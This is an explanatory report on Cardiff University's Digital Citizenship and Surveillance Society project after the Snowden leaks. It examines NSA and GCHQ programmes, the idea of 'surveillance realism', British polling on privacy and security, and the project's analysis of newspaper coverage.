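# Arne Hintz and the Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society project after the Snowden leaks

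## The Snowden leaks and the Cardiff project that studied their effects

Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society was a research project at Cardiff University that ran from 2014 to 2016. Arne Hintz, a media scholar in the university's journalism school, led it with funding from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder of British social science. The project studied Britain after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing secret files that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The files described surveillance by the NSA and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). The Cardiff researchers asked how these revelations affected the public, political activists, the press, surveillance law and the technical standards of the internet. Their best-known idea is "surveillance realism", the unease of people who dislike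 surveillance but can no longer imagine society without it.

### What the files described

Snowden had been a system administrator for the CIA and then a contractor at the NSA. In May 2013, as Cheney-Lippold (2016) recounts in *Jus Algoritmi*, he arrived in Hong Kong with tens of thousands of classified documents on four laptops. The Guardian and the Washington Post published the first stories the following month.

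One of the programmes they reported was PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails, photographs, chats and connection logs from American internet companies, including Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Apple. On a slide that Snowden leaked, the NSA described this as collection "directly from the servers" of the companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government watchdog, reviewed the programme in 2014 and described a narrower procedure. An analyst starts from a lead about a particular person and finds a "selector" that the person uses, such as an email address or a phone number. Keywords and personal names do not qualify. The analyst must then establish that the person is neither American nor in the United States, and is likely to communicate foreign intelligence. Two senior analysts check the request before it goes to the company, which must comply.

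In bulk collection, an agency first gathers communications data on a large population and then looks for suspects in it. The main American case concerned telephone records. *Journalism, citizenship and surveillance* (Wahl-Jorgensen, Hintz and colleagues, 2017) reports that the metadata of billions of calls was collected from Verizon and other large phone companies. Metadata is data about a communication, such as who, when and where, but not what anyone said. Cheney-Lippold compares it to the outside of an envelope. Metadata is less harmless than this comparison makes it sound, because a year of somebody's envelopes would show who their doctor, lawyer and friends are.

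Under the British programme, Tempora, GCHQ had since 2011 been intercepting the fibre-optic cables that carry internet data in and out of the UK, according to a Guardian report of 21 June 2013 summarised by Human Rights Watch (2013). It could keep the data for up to 30 days for analysis, according to HuffPost UK's *GCHQ Secretly Accessed Fibre-Optic Cables For Phone And Internet Spying*, and it shared material with the NSA. GCHQ would not discuss intelligence matters but insisted that it was "scrupulous" in obeying the law. Critics call this mass surveillance because a cable carries the traffic of everyone who uses it, whether or not they are suspects.

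Targeted collection can also be large, so its distinction from bulk collection is only partly reassuring. The NSA tapped cables too, on American soil, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that it kept only what matched a selector, which came to about 26.5 million internet transactions a year in 2011.

### The people and the grant

Sources differ on how long the project lasted. The UK Data Service record of the project's data, *Digital citizenship and surveillance society* (Hintz, 2017), gives 1 October 2014 to 31 July 2016, under grant ES/L01310X/1. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society* gives January 2015 to January 2016. Cardiff University's June 2016 press release, *British citizens worry about their online presence amid state surveillance concerns*, refers to the past 18 months. Only the data record is tied to the grant, so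 its dates are the ones to use. The 18 months probably count from the start of the actual research, around the turn of 2015.

The project had five investigators. Hintz was the principal investigator and worked mainly on policy, co-writing both of the project's journal articles on surveillance law. Lina Dencik, also at Cardiff, studied the public and activists. Karin Wahl-Jorgensen, also at Cardiff, led the research on news media, as Schapals reported from the closing workshop in London. Ian Brown of Oxford University wrote on policy with Hintz. Michael Rogers, who covered technology, is listed in some of the project's documents under Delft University of Technology and in others under Briar, a project to build a secure messaging app. Jonathan Cable, Lucy Bennett, Gregory Taylor and Grace Eden co-wrote the main articles with the investigators.

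The Cardiff team was openly involved in the debate it studied. Hintz and Dencik said in their 2015 talk *Media Coverage and the Public in the Surveillance Society* that the project's advisory board included people from the Open Rights Group and Privacy International, which both campaign for digital rights. According to Cardiff University's project description, *Digital citizenship and surveillance society*, the project aimed to "both capture and actively contribute to" the changes under study, partly by helping civil society groups to shape policy. This involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason for other researchers to check the team's reading of its material. They can do so because the team deposited that material with the UK Data Archive, including interview and focus group transcripts and the coded data on press and blogs.

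### Citizens who act and citizens who are sorted

*Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society* (Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen, 2017), the introduction to the project's main results, defines digital citizenship by what people do rather than the passport they hold. People make themselves citizens by campaigning, protesting or arguing online. Much of this definition comes from the social theorists Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert, who see claiming a right as the central act of a citizen.

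In *Citizen Snowden*, Isin and Ruppert (2017) applied the idea to Snowden himself. He had broken American law, asked 21 countries for asylum and received temporary refuge in Russia, and no state recognised his act as that of a citizen. The political theorist William Scheuerman had already defended the leak as civil disobedience in the tradition of Thoreau, Gandhi and King, who broke the law openly, for reasons of conscience, to change it. Isin and Ruppert go further, pointing out that Snowden looked beyond American law to the Nuremberg principle that individuals have international duties above obedience to their own state. He also claimed digital rights that would hold across borders and do not yet exist in any law.

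Isin and Ruppert draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin to explain how people can claim a right that does not exist. Austin pointed out that some sentences do things instead of describing them. A promise, for example, is neither true nor false, but it can succeed or fail, depending partly on whether others take it up. Isin and Ruppert add rights claims to Austin's list of such acts. They cite as precedents the movements for suffrage and same-sex marriage, whose members used the rights they had to demand the ones they lacked. On this view, Snowden performed an international citizenship that is still "to come". No survey could refute this interpretation, but if a claim needs others to take it up to succeed, it matters a good deal whether people in Britain had understood what Snowden was claiming, and the Cardiff team could ask them.

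Hintz and colleagues think the idea of the active citizen describes only part of digital citizenship. Citizens' online activity also leaves data, which companies and state agencies use to put people into categories. These categories can affect what someone pays for insurance, how easily they cross a border or whether the police take an interest in them. People seldom know which categories they are in and have little means of redress. Hintz and colleagues note that the French word *surveillance* means supervision, and they describe the digital citizen as both active and supervised. They suggest that a state would want this supervision because old ties to nation and organisation have loosened, and profiling lets the authorities reassemble scattered individuals into a population they can govern. The introduction asserts this large claim about motive more than it demonstrates it.

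The US Constitution protects citizens from NSA surveillance in ways that it does not protect foreigners abroad, but an email account doesn't show its owner's nationality. Hintz and colleagues write that the agency therefore analyses phone numbers, internet addresses, language and contacts, and treats a person as foreign if at least 51% of the results suggest they are. An American with a valid passport and many friends overseas could lose the protection without finding out.

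The evidence for the 51% figure is weaker than this suggests. It comes from Cheney-Lippold, who took it from a Washington Post report that NSA analysts chose search terms "designed to produce at least 51 percent confidence" that a target was foreign. Being 51% confident is different from having 51% of the data point abroad, since one good piece of evidence can outweigh a hundred foreign emails. Cheney-Lippold also concedes that the exact process is unknown and that a human analyst may be making the judgement. PCLOB had already rejected the figure in 2014, three years before the Cardiff introduction came out. Its review confirmed the government's position that this is not a "51% to 49% test" and that analysts must weigh all the circumstances and resolve any conflicting evidence before they target anyone. The US Department of Justice reviewed a year of these decisions and found that 0.4% had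 targeted an account or number whose user was American or in the United States, though this counts only the mistakes that the NSA later noticed.

The arithmetic in the example is therefore probably wrong. The broader point is still right, because the board also reports that officials secretly infer a person's legal status from data, and that the surveillance court reviews the general procedures but not the individual decisions. The NSA's 2009 rules, which Cheney-Lippold quotes from the leaked files, went further and required analysts to presume that a person whose location was unknown was not American unless something indicated otherwise. This matters less for the British public, because the NSA counts a Briton in Britain as a foreigner under any of these methods.

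### The standard and the four strands

After describing the threats to digital citizenship, Hintz and colleagues list what it would need. Infrastructure matters because the internet's code and standards determine what people can do online. The law has to protect privacy and free expression, or users depend on the goodwill of companies. People also need to know how agencies intervene in their communications, which Hintz and colleagues treat as a job for journalism, and to be able to use platforms and tools with that knowledge in mind. Each of these conditions corresponds to one of the project's four strands of research.

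| Condition | Strand | What the researchers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Secure infrastructure | Technology | Which systems do surveillance programmes exploit, and have technical standards helped or hindered them? |
| Enabling law and regulation | Policy | What rules govern digital surveillance in and by the UK, and what reforms are under way? |
| Adequate public knowledge | News media | How did the British media represent the leaks, and how did journalists respond? |
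| Informed use of technology | Civil society | What do people know, are their everyday habits changing, and what are activists doing? |

The four conditions match the project's strands a little too neatly. The strands were in the project's plan from the start, whereas the introduction with the conditions dates from January 2017, five months after the grant ended. Whichever the authors thought of first, the project judged Britain against a demanding standard that it had set itself. They call it an "ideal configuration" in which people have "comprehensive self-determination" in a world of data, and probably no country with an intelligence service would meet it.

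Nothing in the four conditions counts in favour of surveillance, so a foiled bombing would not improve Britain's score. Somebody who thinks that safety from attack is a condition of citizenship could accept every finding and still reach a different verdict. The evidence of what newspapers printed and what people said in focus groups is useful to anyone, but the judgement that digital citizenship is in trouble depends on accepting the four conditions. The project also cannot show whether Britain did worse than its neighbours, because it studied one country. Hintz and Dencik warned their German audience in 2015 not to expect many international comparisons.

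### Where the results appeared

The project published most of its findings on 15 February 2017, in a special section of the International Journal of Communication that its five investigators edited. Annenberg Press' *International Journal of Communication Publishes Special Section Digital Citizenship and Surveillance Society* (2017) lists an introduction, four articles from the project, four by invited scholars and two commentaries. The project's articles cover one strand each. Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Taylor wrote on the press, Dencik and Cable on the public and activists, Hintz and Brown on the law, and Rogers and Eden on technical standards.

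Besides Isin and Ruppert, the invited scholars were David Lyon, Adrienne Russell and Silvio Waisbord. Lyon wrote about how people themselves take part in surveillance by sharing so much online. Russell and Waisbord followed the Snowden stories as they moved between established media and newer outlets. Mark Andrejevic argued that predictive policing replaces political debate about preventing crime with technical pre-emption.

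Two campaigners wrote the commentaries. Gus Hosein, the director of Privacy International, questioned whether rights and security should be treated as a trade-off. Ben Wizner of the American Civil Liberties Union, who was Snowden's lawyer, was more optimistic than the collection's editors and argued that American courts, Congress, media and technology companies had all changed their behaviour substantially since the leaks. The collection contained little other dissent, and no contributor argued the case for the intelligence agencies.

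A special issue of the journal Digital Journalism, introduced by Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues, followed the same year. Its articles went beyond Britain to topics such as Dutch coverage of Snowden and how journalists and academics had neglected Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing agreement between the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The three Cardiff investigators, Hintz, Dencik and Wahl-Jorgensen, then wrote *Digital citizenship in a datafied society* (2018) without Brown and Rogers. The book uses the Snowden leaks to introduce the wider subject of datafication, the turning of everyday activity into data that others can store, analyse and act on. It argues that any account of citizenship now has to start from the fact that institutions monitor and profile citizens. Regulation, the media and public understanding each have one of the book's six chapters, and the others deal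 with citizenship, datafication and resistance. Technical standards, which were a strand of the original project, have no chapter of their own.

The project's claims about Britain are the most open to dispute. One question is whether the public and the activists consented to surveillance or had resigned themselves to it. Another is whether newspapers made mass surveillance seem normal or reported a security story much as their readers would have seen it anyway. A third is whether the reforms after Snowden, in the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 and in the internet's technical standards, restrained surveillance or confirmed it.

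## Did the British public and activists consent to surveillance or resign themselves to it?

After the Snowden leaks, people in the United States and Germany demonstrated against mass surveillance. The British response was much quieter, although GCHQ was central to the leaks. The Cardiff researchers came to believe that most people in Britain disliked the surveillance but saw no way of stopping it, though the quiet response could also mean that most people thought it was reasonable.

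### The case for consent

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), which oversees the British intelligence agencies, questioned civil liberties campaigners in October 2014. When asked, the campaigners said they would still reject bulk interception even if it had led to the arrest of terrorists. Isabella Sankey of the campaign group Liberty said that some preventable things will always happen, and that this is "the price you pay to live in a free society". The committee replied in its report that it could not accept letting attacks happen for the sake of privacy, and did not believe "the vast majority of the British public would" either.

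The committee also thought that critics had wrongly described what the public would be consenting to. According to its report, GCHQ could tap only a small percentage of the 100,000 links that make up the internet, its computers discarded most of the traffic on the links it chose, and analysts read a tiny fraction of the rest. The published version has most of the figures blacked out, so readers can't check how small these fractions are. The committee conceded that the number of people whose communications cross the tapped links is "extremely large".

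It cited no survey for its claim about the public, although one was available. In early 2014, the polling company TNS BMRB asked people to choose between two statements. Cable (2015) reports in *UK Public Opinion Review* that 71% agreed the government should reduce the threat from terrorists and serious criminals even if this threatens privacy, while 29% put privacy first. In the same poll, 64% backed monitoring the communications of the public at large to catch such people. More respondents worried about data collection by social media sites (60%) than by the British government (43%).

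People can give this kind of consent without knowing how Tempora works, just as they can support a police force without reading its operating manual. They can reasonably leave the details to others as long as somebody is checking. The committee made its own approval conditional on tight control and proper safeguards.

### From unease to inaction

Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, think this interpretation mistakes silence for agreement. They adapted the term "surveillance realism" from *Capitalist Realism* (2009), in which the cultural theorist Mark Fisher described a widespread sense that capitalism is the only workable system and that nobody can imagine a coherent alternative. People can feel this way while knowing that capitalism harms them. Surveillance realism is the same attitude towards surveillance.

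In Dencik and Cable's account, people start out uneasy about the collection of their data, but they seldom form a definite opinion because they don't know who collects what, or why. Every phone call, bus journey and card payment leaves a record, and politicians and newspapers justify surveillance by pointing to terrorism, so it comes to seem ordinary and necessary. People conclude that they can't do much about it and that resistance is for experts. They change a privacy setting or avoid a risky search, and otherwise trust that they are too uninteresting to attract attention. Eventually they stop considering that society could work differently. Dencik and Cable conclude that such people have not given informed consent, and that the state cannot claim democratic legitimacy from their silence.

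### The focus groups and interviews

The researchers ran ten focus groups between February and August 2015, with 52 people in all. They chose varied groups, including students in Cardiff, high earners in London, pensioners in Manchester and separate groups of young Muslim men and women. To avoid attracting people who already had strong views, they said beforehand only that the discussion was about digital media. After asking what participants knew about surveillance and Snowden, they handed out a BBC summary of the leaks.

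Most participants knew very little about Snowden. Several confused him with Chelsea Manning or Julian Assange, and one believed that he was in jail. The word "metadata" also meant little to them, but once the moderator gave examples such as location records, they generally agreed that collecting it was surveillance. Bakir, Cable and colleagues (2015), in *Public Feeling on Privacy, Security and Surveillance*, concluded from this that the British public, unlike its government, sees bulk collection as mass surveillance. Ten discussions steered by a moderator are weak evidence for a claim about the whole public. They also don't settle whether people objected, since participants described CCTV as surveillance too, and some associated surveillance with security and order.

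After reading the summary, most participants thought the leaks were in the public interest, and they often described Snowden as "brave". Many also thought terrorism and crime justified some surveillance. A woman in the Manchester group said the government "has got to be on their toes". Others sounded much more like the resigned citizens the theory describes. One of the young Muslim men said, "It's just going to happen. Get used to it, I guess."

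Muslim participants had stronger worries than most. One young woman in Cardiff thought it obvious that the authorities watched Muslims more than other people. Another had been scared to search for ISIS on Google when it was in the news, in case somebody thought she was planning to go to Syria. This is a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activity because they may be watched. Dencik and Cable cite larger studies that found similar effects. After the leaks, other researchers found declines in privacy-sensitive Google searches and in views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism, and PEN American Center found writers censoring themselves. These studies are good evidence that surveillance deters lawful activity, but they don't show whether people consent to it or are resigned to it, because someone may support GCHQ's powers and still avoid a search that would look suspicious.

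Hardly anyone in the groups used encryption or the anonymous browser Tor. Participants found such tools inconvenient or too technical, and some associated them with people who were "up to something".

Dencik and Cable expected more resistance from activists, and interviewed 11 of them between March and June 2015, from organisations including Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress and the Stop the War Coalition. British activists had long experience of undercover police in their ranks, so the leaks surprised few of them. The interviewee from Campaign Against Arms Trade said that Snowden had not changed how the group worked in any way. Some activists met face to face for sensitive matters, but most left the issue of digital surveillance to specialist organisations, whose aims they supported but whose work they felt unable to join. openDemocracy's *Undigested Snowden* describes separate research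 with the University of St Andrews, which also found that British activists had no coherent response.

The specialists are absent from the interviews partly because the researchers drew on their existing contacts and deliberately looked for groups that did not work on digital rights. Unsurprisingly, these groups treated digital rights as somebody else's job. Some of the activists also had reasons for not using encryption that don't sound like resignation. The trade unionist would have used it if there had been evidence of a problem. The interviewee from ACORN, a community organising group, had largely given it up because open organisations seemed more effective than small secretive ones. Dencik and Cable see in such remarks a wish to stay safely within the mainstream, but the remarks could equally be judgements about tactics.

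### What the polls measured

Focus groups can show how people express resignation, but not how common it is. The project's evidence on that was Cable's review of 38 opinion polls taken after the leaks, and the poll results depend heavily on the question asked.

| Poll | Question, in brief | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNS, February 2014 | Should the government reduce the terrorist and criminal threat even if this threatens privacy? | 71% | 29% |
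| YouGov, November 2014 | Would you let GCHQ monitor all your communications if it helps prevent terrorism? | 51% | 41% |
| YouGov for Amnesty, March 2015 | Should the government intercept, store and analyse all citizens' internet and phone use? | 36% | 44% |
| YouGov, March 2015 | If GCHQ could collect everyone's communications, would you trust it not to abuse this? | 34% | 42% |

Support for surveillance is highest when pollsters mention terrorists and assume that surveillance works against them. The TNS question also had no middle option, and it asked about the goal of catching terrorists, which few people oppose.

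Cable found an even clearer example in two YouGov polls about David Miranda, the partner of the journalist Glenn Greenwald. In August 2013 police detained Miranda at Heathrow under terrorism law while he was carrying material connected with the leaks. In the first poll, 37% thought this an appropriate use of the law and 44% did not. In the second, published two days later, YouGov mentioned that ministers believed the material could damage national security, and 46% thought the police were right while 36% thought them wrong.

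Bakir and colleagues used the polls to argue that the public was "consistently opposed to bulk data collection", but they repeatedly call results of 42%, 44% and 46% majorities when these were only the largest groups. More seriously, they give incomplete results for a June 2013 YouGov poll about giving the police and security services access to phone and internet companies' records, though not to the content of messages. They report that 43% said this went too far and 38% called it a good idea, but not that another 9%, recorded in Cable's review, thought it did not go far enough. With these included, 47% wanted this power or more, against 43% who thought it went too far. When YouGov repeated the question in July 2014, the figures were 47% to 41%. Both polls found slightly more support than opposition, the reverse of what Bakir and colleagues describe.

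The report's claims about age are better supported. In the June 2013 poll, 50% of people aged 18 to 24 said the proposal went too far and 28% called it a good idea, while among the over-60s the figures were 36% and 49%. But when YouGov asked in October 2013 about storing the details of "ordinary people's communications", the over-60s opposed it by 45% to 41%.

Pollsters asked almost the same question in 2013 and 2019, so the answers can show a trend. In June 2013, 19% of respondents wanted more protection for privacy even if this limited the fight against terrorism, 42% wanted more powers for the security forces at the expense of privacy, and 29% thought the balance about right. By February 2019, according to YouGov, the figures were 15%, 39% and 28%. *Security Trumps Privacy in British Attitudes to Cyber-Surveillance*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, reports somewhat more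 support for privacy, at 26%, but 56% still favoured more security or the existing balance. The 2019 figures cover the period in which resignation was supposed to have set in, but they are nearly eight years old and may not describe current opinion.

These results pose a problem for surveillance realism. Resigned people should still be able to tell a pollster what they want, since answering takes no courage or technical skill. If most Britons disliked the surveillance and merely felt unable to stop it, one would expect more than 15% to have asked for more privacy. Dencik and Cable could fairly answer that the question presents privacy and security as a trade-off. They could also say that people have absorbed the official justification, but those people would have been persuaded, perhaps by bad arguments, rather than resigned. The polls are compatible with resignation among the roughly two-fifths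 who object when nobody mentions terrorism, but they don't support describing the whole public as resigned.

Some people fit neither theory, because they had not consented to surveillance but were not uneasy about it either. When YouGov asked about GCHQ's monitoring of online behaviour in June 2014, the largest group, 35%, thought it was wrong but were not worried by it. Slightly fewer, 32%, thought it was wrong and worrying.

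### Telling resignation from consent

Dencik and Cable say that their groups are not statistically representative. Half of the 52 participants were in Cardiff or Treorchy in south Wales, none of the groups met in Scotland or Northern Ireland, and about a third of the participants were in the Muslim, South Asian and African Caribbean groups. This was a sensible way to find a range of experiences, but the publicity left out the caveat about representativeness. Wired-Gov's *Public resigned to data collection and surveillance* (2017) announced "a widespread sense amongst the public that surveillance is inevitable".

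Dencik also declared that "we are living in a state of Surveillance Realism" before the first focus group met. The statement appeared in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, a blog post with the same title as the later article, written after Dencik attended a debate at the London School of Economics. Cardiff University's journalism blog dates the post to 23 January 2015. It already described activists who shrugged their shoulders at the leaks. Researchers are entitled to begin with a hypothesis, but here the person who had announced the conclusion also helped to collect and interpret the material. The focus groups are therefore better treated as illustrations of the idea than as an independent test of it.

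The researchers also did not consistently distinguish resignation from acceptance. In the blog post, people "accept" surveillance as inevitable. *Living in Surveillance Society*, a 2016 conference paper from the project, examines how far the public had "internalized and accepted" the press's justifications. The 2017 article states that surveillance realism is not acceptance, but Dencik (2018), in *Surveillance Realism and the Politics of Imagination*, uses the term for "the nature of acceptance and resignation". If the term covers both, people who accept surveillance can no longer be evidence against surveillance realism.

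The study barely examined the theory's most distinctive claim, which is about imagination. The discussion themes covered knowledge, attitudes, worries and online habits, but not what a society with less surveillance might look like. The activists clearly said that the state's powers should be pushed back, so they could at least imagine that much.

In 2014, a European project called SurPRISE brought together about 2,000 people from nine countries to discuss security technologies at length. Bakir and colleagues report that the British participants asked for an independent regulator, laws that people can understand and access to the information that the security services hold on them. Most feared abuse, yet 56% supported deep packet inspection, in which computers open and analyse messages as they cross a network. This looks like conditional consent from people who had time to think. But 80%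 also agreed that governments might as well use such technologies since they exist, which Dencik could fairly call surveillance realism.

Dencik would probably not count a regulator as an alternative. In her 2018 article, she criticises campaigners for trying to limit the harms of mass data collection instead of questioning whether it should happen at all. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as an alternative. If only a society without mass data collection counts, nearly every moderate reformer is a surveillance realist by definition.

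The project's own 2015 report describes the public as resigned, but also warns that people may well "refuse this surveillance" unless the government makes it acceptable. Both statements could be true, since resigned people might refuse if refusing became easy enough, but they lead to opposite predictions about the near future. The evidence for refusal was mainly that people defend themselves against advertisers. About 22% of British adults online had at some point downloaded ad-blocking software. Of those asked why they blocked advertisements, however, 73% said that the advertisements interrupted them and only 31% mentioned privacy. Cable's review offers better evidence from a 2014 Ipsos poll, in which 31% of people said they had changed their online behaviour since the leaks.

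A better test would ask the same people whether they want the surveillance and whether they think they could change it. People who oppose it and feel powerless are resigned, while people consent if they would keep it even when they could abolish it. Cable's review describes no poll that combined the two questions. Researchers could also explain to people what GCHQ collects and who oversees it, then see whether support rises or falls. Or they could offer a private service as cheap and convenient as the usual one, and resigned people should switch to it. A service that encrypts everything by default would not test for resignation, because its users would be protected without having made a choice.

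### Surveillance culture and digital resignation

*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines resignation as what happens when people want to control the information that digital companies have about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow regard this as a rational response to consumer surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Dencik gives the examples of obscure privacy agreements and services that shut out anyone who won't share their data. The concept is narrower than surveillance realism and easier to test, because it does not depend on what people can imagine. However, it concerns companies, and people cannot opt out of GCHQ's surveillance by closing an account.

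The sociologist David Lyon's concept of "surveillance culture" puts more weight on what people do themselves. In Dencik's summary, people take part in surveillance when they share their lives online, and watching and being watched become everyday habits. People enjoy some of this participation, which descriptions of them as resigned tend to leave out. Dencik uses Lyon's idea to explain why people find it hard to imagine alternatives, but they might also not want an alternative to something they like.

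Later writers have sometimes blurred these distinctions. Popescu, Baruh and Sudhakar, who studied university staff working with data, treat surveillance realism as another name for privacy cynicism, a mixture of mistrust, powerlessness and resignation. This makes the term more useful for surveys but leaves out Fisher's point about imagination.

Experience of surveillance may not always make people more worried about it. In 2025, Bolin and co-authors reported on the legacy of authoritarian surveillance, using interviews, focus groups and a survey of 3,221 people. They propose that people who lived under it are, if anything, less critical of surveillance today. Someone who remembers a secret police force may find GCHQ mild by comparison. The Muslim participants in Cardiff, who were more worried than others, believed that the state was watching them now.

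### Surveillance as a question of social justice

Drawing on the activist interviews, Dencik, Hintz and Cable observe in the 2016 article *Towards data justice* that resistance after Snowden consisted mainly of encryption and of lobbying for privacy and data protection. Both need expertise, so activists without it had little to contribute. The article proposes "data justice", which means treating surveillance as part of the injustices that these activists already fight. For example, an anti-racist group could campaign against the profiling of minorities, and a trade union against the monitoring of workers. In 2017, Dencik and Hintz co-founded Cardiff's Data Justice Lab, named after the idea.

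The focus groups give the proposal some support. The young Muslims worried less about privacy in the abstract than about the state singling out people like them, and a campaign against discrimination would address that concern directly. Dencik objects to campaigns that present targeted surveillance as the benign alternative to mass surveillance, because the state has long targeted particular communities and dissenters. But the SurPRISE participants found targeted surveillance much more acceptable than blanket surveillance, so a movement that rejects both would lack the support of many people who dislike only bulk collection.

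Some groups have opposed surveillance without any special interest in technology or expertise in encryption. Lee Ludvigsen (2026), for example, examines how football supporters' movements contest surveillance and form coalitions with others.

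## Did British newspapers make mass surveillance seem normal?

Dencik and Cable held the press partly responsible for surveillance realism. In *The Normalization of Surveillance and the Invisibility of Digital Citizenship*, Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Taylor (2017) examined what newspapers printed and concluded that the press normalised surveillance while blogs contested it. A less critical explanation is that Britain was divided about surveillance, as the polls suggest, and that newspapers reported the dispute fairly evenly.

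Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues take the idea of normalisation from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who studied how institutions and everyday language establish what counts as normal. They think newspapers can normalise surveillance by printing more arguments for it than against it, or by seldom mentioning that agencies collect data on ordinary people, which leaves readers little to object to. A newspaper that omits this could make mass surveillance seem normal even if it gives both sides equal space.

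### Five events and 787 stories

The researchers searched a newspaper database for Snowden, the NSA, GCHQ and the leaked programmes, and chose five events at which coverage peaked. They coded 538 stories, including opinion pieces, from eleven national newspapers and their weekend editions. They also coded 249 stories from blogs, a broad category that included the Huffington Post, technology sites such as The Register and political sites such as ConservativeHome.

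| Event | Dates sampled | Share of newspaper stories |
|---|---|---|
| First leaks and Snowden's unmasking | 10–14 June 2013 | 22.3% |
| Spying on embassies and world leaders | 30 June–14 July and 22 October–4 November 2013 | 25.1% |
| Detention of David Miranda | 19 August–15 September 2013 | 23.2% |
| Parliament's report on the murder of Lee Rigby | 17 November–14 December 2014 | 14.5% |
| Charlie Hebdo attack in Paris | 9 January–5 February 2015 | 14.9% |

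Rigby was a British soldier whose killers were already known to MI5. *The Press, Snowden and Mass Surveillance* (Cable, 2015) recounts that after the report came out, Prime Minister David Cameron called on technology companies to help fight terrorism because the killers had communicated through Facebook. After the Charlie Hebdo attack, Cameron argued that a government with a warrant should be able to access any communication.

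The most common opinion in newspapers was that surveillance is acceptable or should increase, with 109 mentions, or 9.0% of all the opinions the coders recorded. The opinion that it is unacceptable or should decrease had 91 mentions, or 7.5%. On blogs, the critical opinion was more than twice as common as the supportive one, at 19.6% to 7.9%. Members of the public made up 22.5% of the surveillance targets identified in newspapers and 43.5% of those on blogs. Politicians and their spokespeople made up 40.8% of newspaper sources, and ordinary citizens 5.9%.

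Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues write at one point that the supportive opinion was "present in 9% of stories", which understates how common it was. Coders could record up to three opinions per story, and 109 mentions in 538 stories would be about 20%.

### Which side did newspapers favour?

A margin of 109 to 91 is weak evidence for the article's conclusion that newspapers were "largely in favor of surveillance". Tossing a coin for each of those 200 mentions would produce a gap at least this wide more than one time in five.

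The Guardian supplied 28% of the stories. Together with its sister paper, the Observer, it carried opinions supporting and criticising surveillance equally, 39 times each. In the other newspapers, supportive mentions outnumbered critical ones by 70 to 52, so the claim that newspapers made surveillance seem normal fits them better than it fits the press as a whole. The Times had 15 supportive mentions and 7 critical ones, and the left-leaning Mirror had 6 and 3. The Independent and the i leaned slightly towards criticism. Some of these figures are too small to mean much. The Daily Star, for example, had the highest proportion of support for surveillance, based on two mentions.

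The Guardian's even score also suggests a weakness in the measure. The paper exposed secret programmes but appears neutral about them, presumably because its reporters also quoted people who defended them.

Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues list ten common opinions. This report adds the division into sides in this table and the totals that follow it.

| Opinion | Side | Newspapers | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|
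| Surveillance is acceptable or should increase | Supportive | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| The leaks compromised intelligence work | Supportive | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Internet companies should do more to fight terror | Supportive | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Surveillance is unacceptable or should decrease | Critical | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| Intelligence services should be more accountable | Critical | 4.4% | 10.6% |
| Privacy is a human right that needs protection | Critical | 4.4% | 7.8% |
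| The leaks are in the public interest | Critical | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Intelligence services should not access personal data | Critical | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| Surveillance is damaging to international relations | Disputed | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| Privacy and national security need balancing | Neither | 4.8% | 4.9% |

In newspapers, supportive opinions come to 21.1% and critical ones to 19.4%. If "damaging to international relations" counts as critical, the critical share rises to 24.8%. This opinion came up mainly in stories about spying on allies, such as the tapping of German chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Cable described the press as "openly more critical" in these stories, but also noticed an assumption in the coverage that spying on the public is acceptable and spying on elites is not. Someone who holds that view can object to the tapping of Merkel's phone but not to Tempora. Since either classification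 is reasonable, the figures do not show which side newspapers favoured.

Even the smaller lead for surveillance depends on which of the project's articles one uses. *Surveillance normalization and critique* (Wahl-Jorgensen, Bennett and Cable, 2017) covers the same 538 stories but puts calls for more accountability at 6.1% instead of 4.4%, which ties the two sides at 21.1%. The ten opinions also make up only about half of those in newspapers, so the other half could give either side the lead.

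The evidence for a contrast with blogs is much stronger. In blogs, critical opinions made up 51.5% and supportive ones 15.0%, and counting the disputed opinion as critical widens the gap.

The near-even split in newspapers resembles the one YouGov found among the public when it asked about access to phone and internet records. Newspapers may have influenced their readers or reflected what readers already thought. When an audience member asked Hintz and Dencik in 2015 why people understood so little about the leaks, Hintz mainly blamed shortcomings in the coverage. His explanation is plausible, but content analysis can't establish it because it doesn't measure what readers took from the coverage.

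### How the choice of events shaped the results

Two of the five events were terrorist attacks or their aftermath, and a third was spying on world leaders. These three accounted for 54.5% of the newspaper stories, so it is unsurprising that terrorists and foreign leaders often appeared as targets. In coverage of the first leaks, which were about mass surveillance, 56.7% of the targets were members of the public.

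The sample also misses some of the most relevant reporting. It begins on 10 June 2013, after the Guardian's first stories about Verizon and PRISM, and leaves out the second half of June, when the Guardian revealed Tempora. Wahl-Jorgensen and colleagues kept the first period short to make the sample manageable. They acknowledge that their choice of events may have exaggerated some themes, such as the responsibilities of social media companies.

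Klomp and van Gorp (2021), in *Setting the Standard*, studied the reporting that this sample missed. They analysed the first online reports on five disclosures in June and July 2013, including PRISM and Tempora, on five British news sites (the Guardian, Telegraph, Independent, Mail and Mirror) and five American ones. These reports tended to give most prominence to critical opinions. Journalists reported the governments' justifications but often quoted other sources who refuted them in the same story. This is good evidence that the press did not simply repeat the official case, although the study covers only the first weeks and combines two countries. Hintz and Dencik also reported that British newspapers described Snowden himself in mostly neutral or positive terms, often as a whistleblower.

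The two studies are compatible if coverage was critical at first and later turned towards security. That shift could be gradual normalisation or a response to the news changing from a leak to a massacre. To tell the difference, researchers would need to compare coverage of similar events at different dates, such as the Tempora story and a later disclosure about bulk collection.

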